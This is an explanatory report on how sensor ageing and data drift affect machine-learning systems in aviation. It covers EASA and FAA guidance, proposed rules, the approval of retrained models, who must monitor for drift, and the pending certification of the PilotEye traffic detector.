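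### Within tolerance but outside the training data

A calibration test checks whether a sensor is accurate enough for its original users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. At 35,000 feet, the US test allows a conventional altimeter to be off by up to 205 feet. Suppose a model's training data came from altimeters whose errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 25 feet. An altimeter that reads 150 feet too high would still pass the test, although its error is six standard deviations from the training average.

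Most other existing checks would miss it too:

| Existing duty | What triggers action | Would it catch this altimeter? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled calibration | An error beyond the tolerance | No, unless someone compares the recorded values |
| Crew or mechanic's defect report | A fault message or visible disagreement | Only if the other altimeter reads very differently |
| Occurrence report | A failure or event that affects safety | Only after the model's error has caused a noticeable event |
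| Approval of a design change | A new part or new software | No, because ageing does not change the design |
| Height monitoring | An altimetry error near or beyond 245 feet | It would measure the error but require no action |

Calibration would usually reveal more if technicians recorded the size of the error instead of only a pass. If the record shows that the altimeter read 150 feet high, for example, an engineer can compare that figure with the previous test and with the training data.

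Occurrence reports depend on somebody noticing a problem. If a traffic detector misses a glider that passes at a safe distance, the pilot may never know there was anything to report.

When a new type of sensor is approved, engineers can also check the model. But a new part can qualify as a direct replacement by meeting the old part's specification, even if its errors differ from those in the training data.

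Existing rules allow a remedy. A company that installs a model on an aircraft must supply maintenance instructions for the installation, and it could use them to set a tighter limit on sensor error. In the example, a limit of 75 feet would allow an altimeter error of up to three standard deviations. An altimeter that starts out accurate and drifts by 8 feet a year would reach that limit in about nine years, but would take about 30 years to reach the 245-foot limit. The airline would therefore have to replace or correct its altimeters about three times as often.

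### Which texts are binding

EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, has no legal force of its own. But the agency can refer to it in an individual certification project, so it can affect what a company has to demonstrate.

Formal rules are at an earlier stage. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes NPA 2025-07 as EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to specific areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August, and its download page still labelled the draft "Proposed" in December.

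| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| Existing airworthiness and maintenance rules | Binding |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) | Non-binding guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposed rules |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Exploratory draft |
| FAA AI safety roadmap (2024) | Non-binding plan |
| Joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard, still in development in late 2025 |

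EASA explains that NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved a delay until 2 August 2028 to the Act's requirements for AI safety components in products under other EU laws. Because the Act affects aviation by amending aviation law, an avionics maker's duty to monitor drift would have to come from rules like EASA's, not from the new date alone.

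### What the 2024 guidance asks of developers

Issue 02 sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Under Objective DA-03, the applicant is to define the parameters of the ODD. DA-04 adds data quality requirements, including accuracy, resolution and timeliness (confidence that the data applies to the period of intended use). A developer with data from three-year-old sensors would struggle to show that the data applies to the next 25 years.

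EASA warns, under objective DM-07 on checking data sets, of the bias that arises when the camera used for design differs from the one aircraft carry. A camera with a hazy window differs from a new one in much the same way.

Objective SA-01 covers the safety assessment before approval. The applicant should detect inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) and make sure the system stays safe when they occur. EASA considers this fairly simple for a few numerical inputs but much harder for images. Even for numerical inputs, this detection misses slow drift that stays within the permitted range. The guidance on redundancy is more helpful. An applicant that relies on duplicate items being independent should check that their errors are uncorrelated, and sensors of the same type and age could fail that check.

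Two further objectives apply after approval. In SA-02, EASA asks the applicant to identify which data to record in service, partly to confirm that its design assumptions still hold. EASA gives the assessment of possible distribution shift as an example. In SA-03, it asks for metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods.

For aircraft, EASA suggests that applicants could meet SA-03 the same way they already propose certification maintenance requirements, which are mandatory periodic checks for hidden faults that would otherwise undermine the safety assessment. Suppose tests show that a model meets its targets as long as the altimeter's error stays within 80 feet of its value in training. If the error drifted by 8 feet a year, a check every ten years would be enough. But the error on one aircraft in SKYbrary's article drifted by 100 feet in a year, which would require checks less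 than ten months apart. The checks would also need an external reference, because ground tests can miss large errors.

SA-02 and SA-03 do not require such a reference. If an altimeter drifted and the autopilot compensated for it, the recorded altitudes could still seem to confirm a company's assumptions. The concept paper's passage on "model drift" has a similar gap. It attributes drift to changes in the environment and the associated data, but an ageing sensor changes the data while the environment stays the same.

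EASA also limits how much harm a wrong output could do by not accepting machine learning, for now, in items at development assurance level A or B. Each function has a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

### The newer proposals

NPA 2025-07 would make monitoring mandatory. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The agency says the problems the proposal addresses include performance that varies over time. The paragraph on risk assessment, which the blog 120magl numbers DS.AI.130, also covers continuous monitoring.

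An airline that has no correct answers to compare a model's outputs with can't measure its performance, and might track only a substitute, such as the share of images that a monitor rejects. In the runway-detection experiment, that share stayed flat while blur doubled the error rate.

Proposed Issue 03 extends the concept paper to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Developers can freeze the model after training, so it need not keep learning in service. But reinforcement learning makes the model more dependent on simulation, which tends to leave out sensor ageing. The draft also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. In that case, nobody on board could notice a change in the system's behaviour.

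Regulators outside Europe may also address data drift after deployment. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage it.

### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train before deployment, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), learning systems would receive extra oversight through operational monitoring and continued safety evaluation. According to the paper, drift monitoring is part of the evidence both kinds of system need, but practical guidance for the operational phase remains vague or relies on processes led by developers and operators. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the FAA and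 EASA were still working out in July 2026 how to adapt existing safety standards.

The European standards body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are writing ED-324/ARP6983 through a joint group, WG-114/G-34. The standard would give developers a common process for building aviation products that contain machine learning. Under existing software standards such as DO-178, engineers start from written requirements, and Werner and Christensen note that these standards are insufficient for systems developed from data.

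In November 2025, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* still listed the working group rather than a finished standard. A finished standard would also be voluntary, although regulators often accept compliance with a standard as a way of meeting their rules. The group has concentrated on models trained before use, so the first version of its standard is unlikely to help a company that wants its model to learn in flight.

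### Frozen models and models that learn in service

EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit continuous learning during operation in certified environments. Developers would instead train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process.

The main argument for freezing a model is that the tests done before approval still apply to the model in flight. Engineers can also reproduce an error by giving the model the same input again. Sourcehere advertises this reproducibility for Ailumina Vista, Daedalean's traffic detector for helicopters, which is frozen like PilotEye. If each model in a fleet of 300 aircraft adapted separately, the airline would soon have 300 different models, and a test of one would reveal little about the others. A model that adapts can also come to treat a faulty sensor as normal, as in the earlier example of the thermocouple that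 read 30 °C high.

The argument for letting a model learn in service is that a frozen model becomes less accurate as its sensors age. Aircraft also age differently, so an update that suits one may not suit another.

This argument is weaker for slow ageing than for sudden change. If a new version takes two years to develop and approve, an altimeter whose error grows by 8 feet a year drifts only 16 feet in that time. A model that learns in service would adapt faster to a new type of sensor or an engine overhaul, but the airline knows the dates of those events and can plan for them.

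Differences between aircraft are a better reason to allow some adjustment, but this doesn't require changing the model's weights. Inertial units already estimate some of their own errors before departure without changing their software. A developer could similarly seek approval for a frozen model with an altimeter correction of up to 50 feet, calculated from an external reference. It is unclear whether EASA would treat an automatically updated correction as learning. It probably would treat test-time adaptation as learning, because that changes the network's own calculations.

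### Approving a retrained model

Installing new model weights on an aircraft counts as a change to its approved design. Under European rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on the characteristics that matter for airworthiness, and major otherwise. An approved design organisation can generally approve minor changes itself, but EASA usually has to approve major ones. A company that wants to make a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate.

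Existing software guidance does not settle whether retraining a network counts as a major change. At levels A and B, a change to the code is major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that earlier tests have verified. At level C, a change is major if it is deep, such as re-engineering the software for a new processor. Retraining leaves the program's structure unchanged but can alter millions of weights, and nobody will have verified a range for each of them. Until EASA gives more specific guidance, developers will probably have to agree on the classification with the agency case by case.

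The new version also needs fresh evidence. Issue 02 recommends strict version control, so that only tested and approved models enter service, and calls for test data that shares no data points with the training data. If a model is retrained on data from aged sensors, the tests should also include data from new sensors, because mechanics will continue to replace parts. A developer who tries ten retrained versions on the same test set and keeps the best has in effect used that set for training, so the final check needs data that was not used to choose the version.

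Ground-based maintenance software is usually not part of the aircraft's approved design, so an airline can often retrain it without a design approval. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA proposes basing the need to qualify such tools on how much people rely on them. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an engine model only suggests extra inspections, the engine still gets its scheduled inspections when the model misses a problem. If the airline uses the model to postpone inspections, a thermocouple that reads low could keep a worn engine in service, so the case for qualification is much stronger.

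### Who has to watch for drift

Under current rules, the holder of the design approval investigates reported problems, the operator keeps each aircraft airworthy, and the maintenance organisation carries out the tasks it receives. Under Issue 02, SA-02 and SA-03 are addressed to the applicant, but continuous safety assessment is also expected in air operations and maintenance. EASA will have to turn this expectation into specific duties for each party in its second proposal.

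The developer knows which sensor errors were in the training data, the operator has the flight records, and the workshop knows when it replaced a sensor and what the old one read. A sensible arrangement would therefore have the developer set the limits and analyse results from the whole fleet, while operators supply flight data and workshops supply calibration values and replacement dates. If the developer does not receive the workshop's records, a new sensor will look like a sudden change in the aircraft.

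The legal duty may also fall on a company that did not build the model. Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer, applied for the supplemental type certificate for PilotEye, and Daedalean supplies the neural network, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. As the certificate holder, Avidyne would have to investigate reported problems, but it would probably need Daedalean's training data to tell whether an ageing camera had caused them.

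Large airlines can already collect the flight data through the monitoring programmes that European rules require them to run. These programmes search flight recordings for unsafe trends, and EASA has been working to make them more effective. The requirement applies to aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, so it does not cover the light aircraft PilotEye is intended for.

Pilots may object to wider use of their data. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that companies should use such data only with pilots' collective consent and within the scope of the originally certified system. It also wants continuous monitoring of AI performance. The two demands are compatible if companies use the data only to check the approved model, but using it to train the next version could go beyond the original scope.

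### The traffic detection system

CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. He probably meant PilotEye or Ailumina Vista. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record that either has been approved.

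The expected certification date has slipped several times. Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*, reported that Avidyne applied in December 2021 and aimed for FAA certification in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (June 2025) described both products as still in certification, at level C. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun to be certified before traffic detection.

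The terms of the continuous safety assessment do not appear to be public either. If the assessment follows SA-02 and SA-03, Avidyne will have to choose what to record and which results require action. One useful measure for an ageing camera would be the percentage of aircraft at a given distance that the detector finds, counting only aircraft that broadcast their position.

Suppose the detector finds 90% of such aircraft at 3 km when new, and a scratched window later reduces this to 80%. Avidyne would need about 70 encounters to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A light aircraft with two such encounters a month would take about three years to reach that number. Pooling data from 35 aircraft would reach it in a month, but would mix results from the scratched window with results from 34 others that might be clean.
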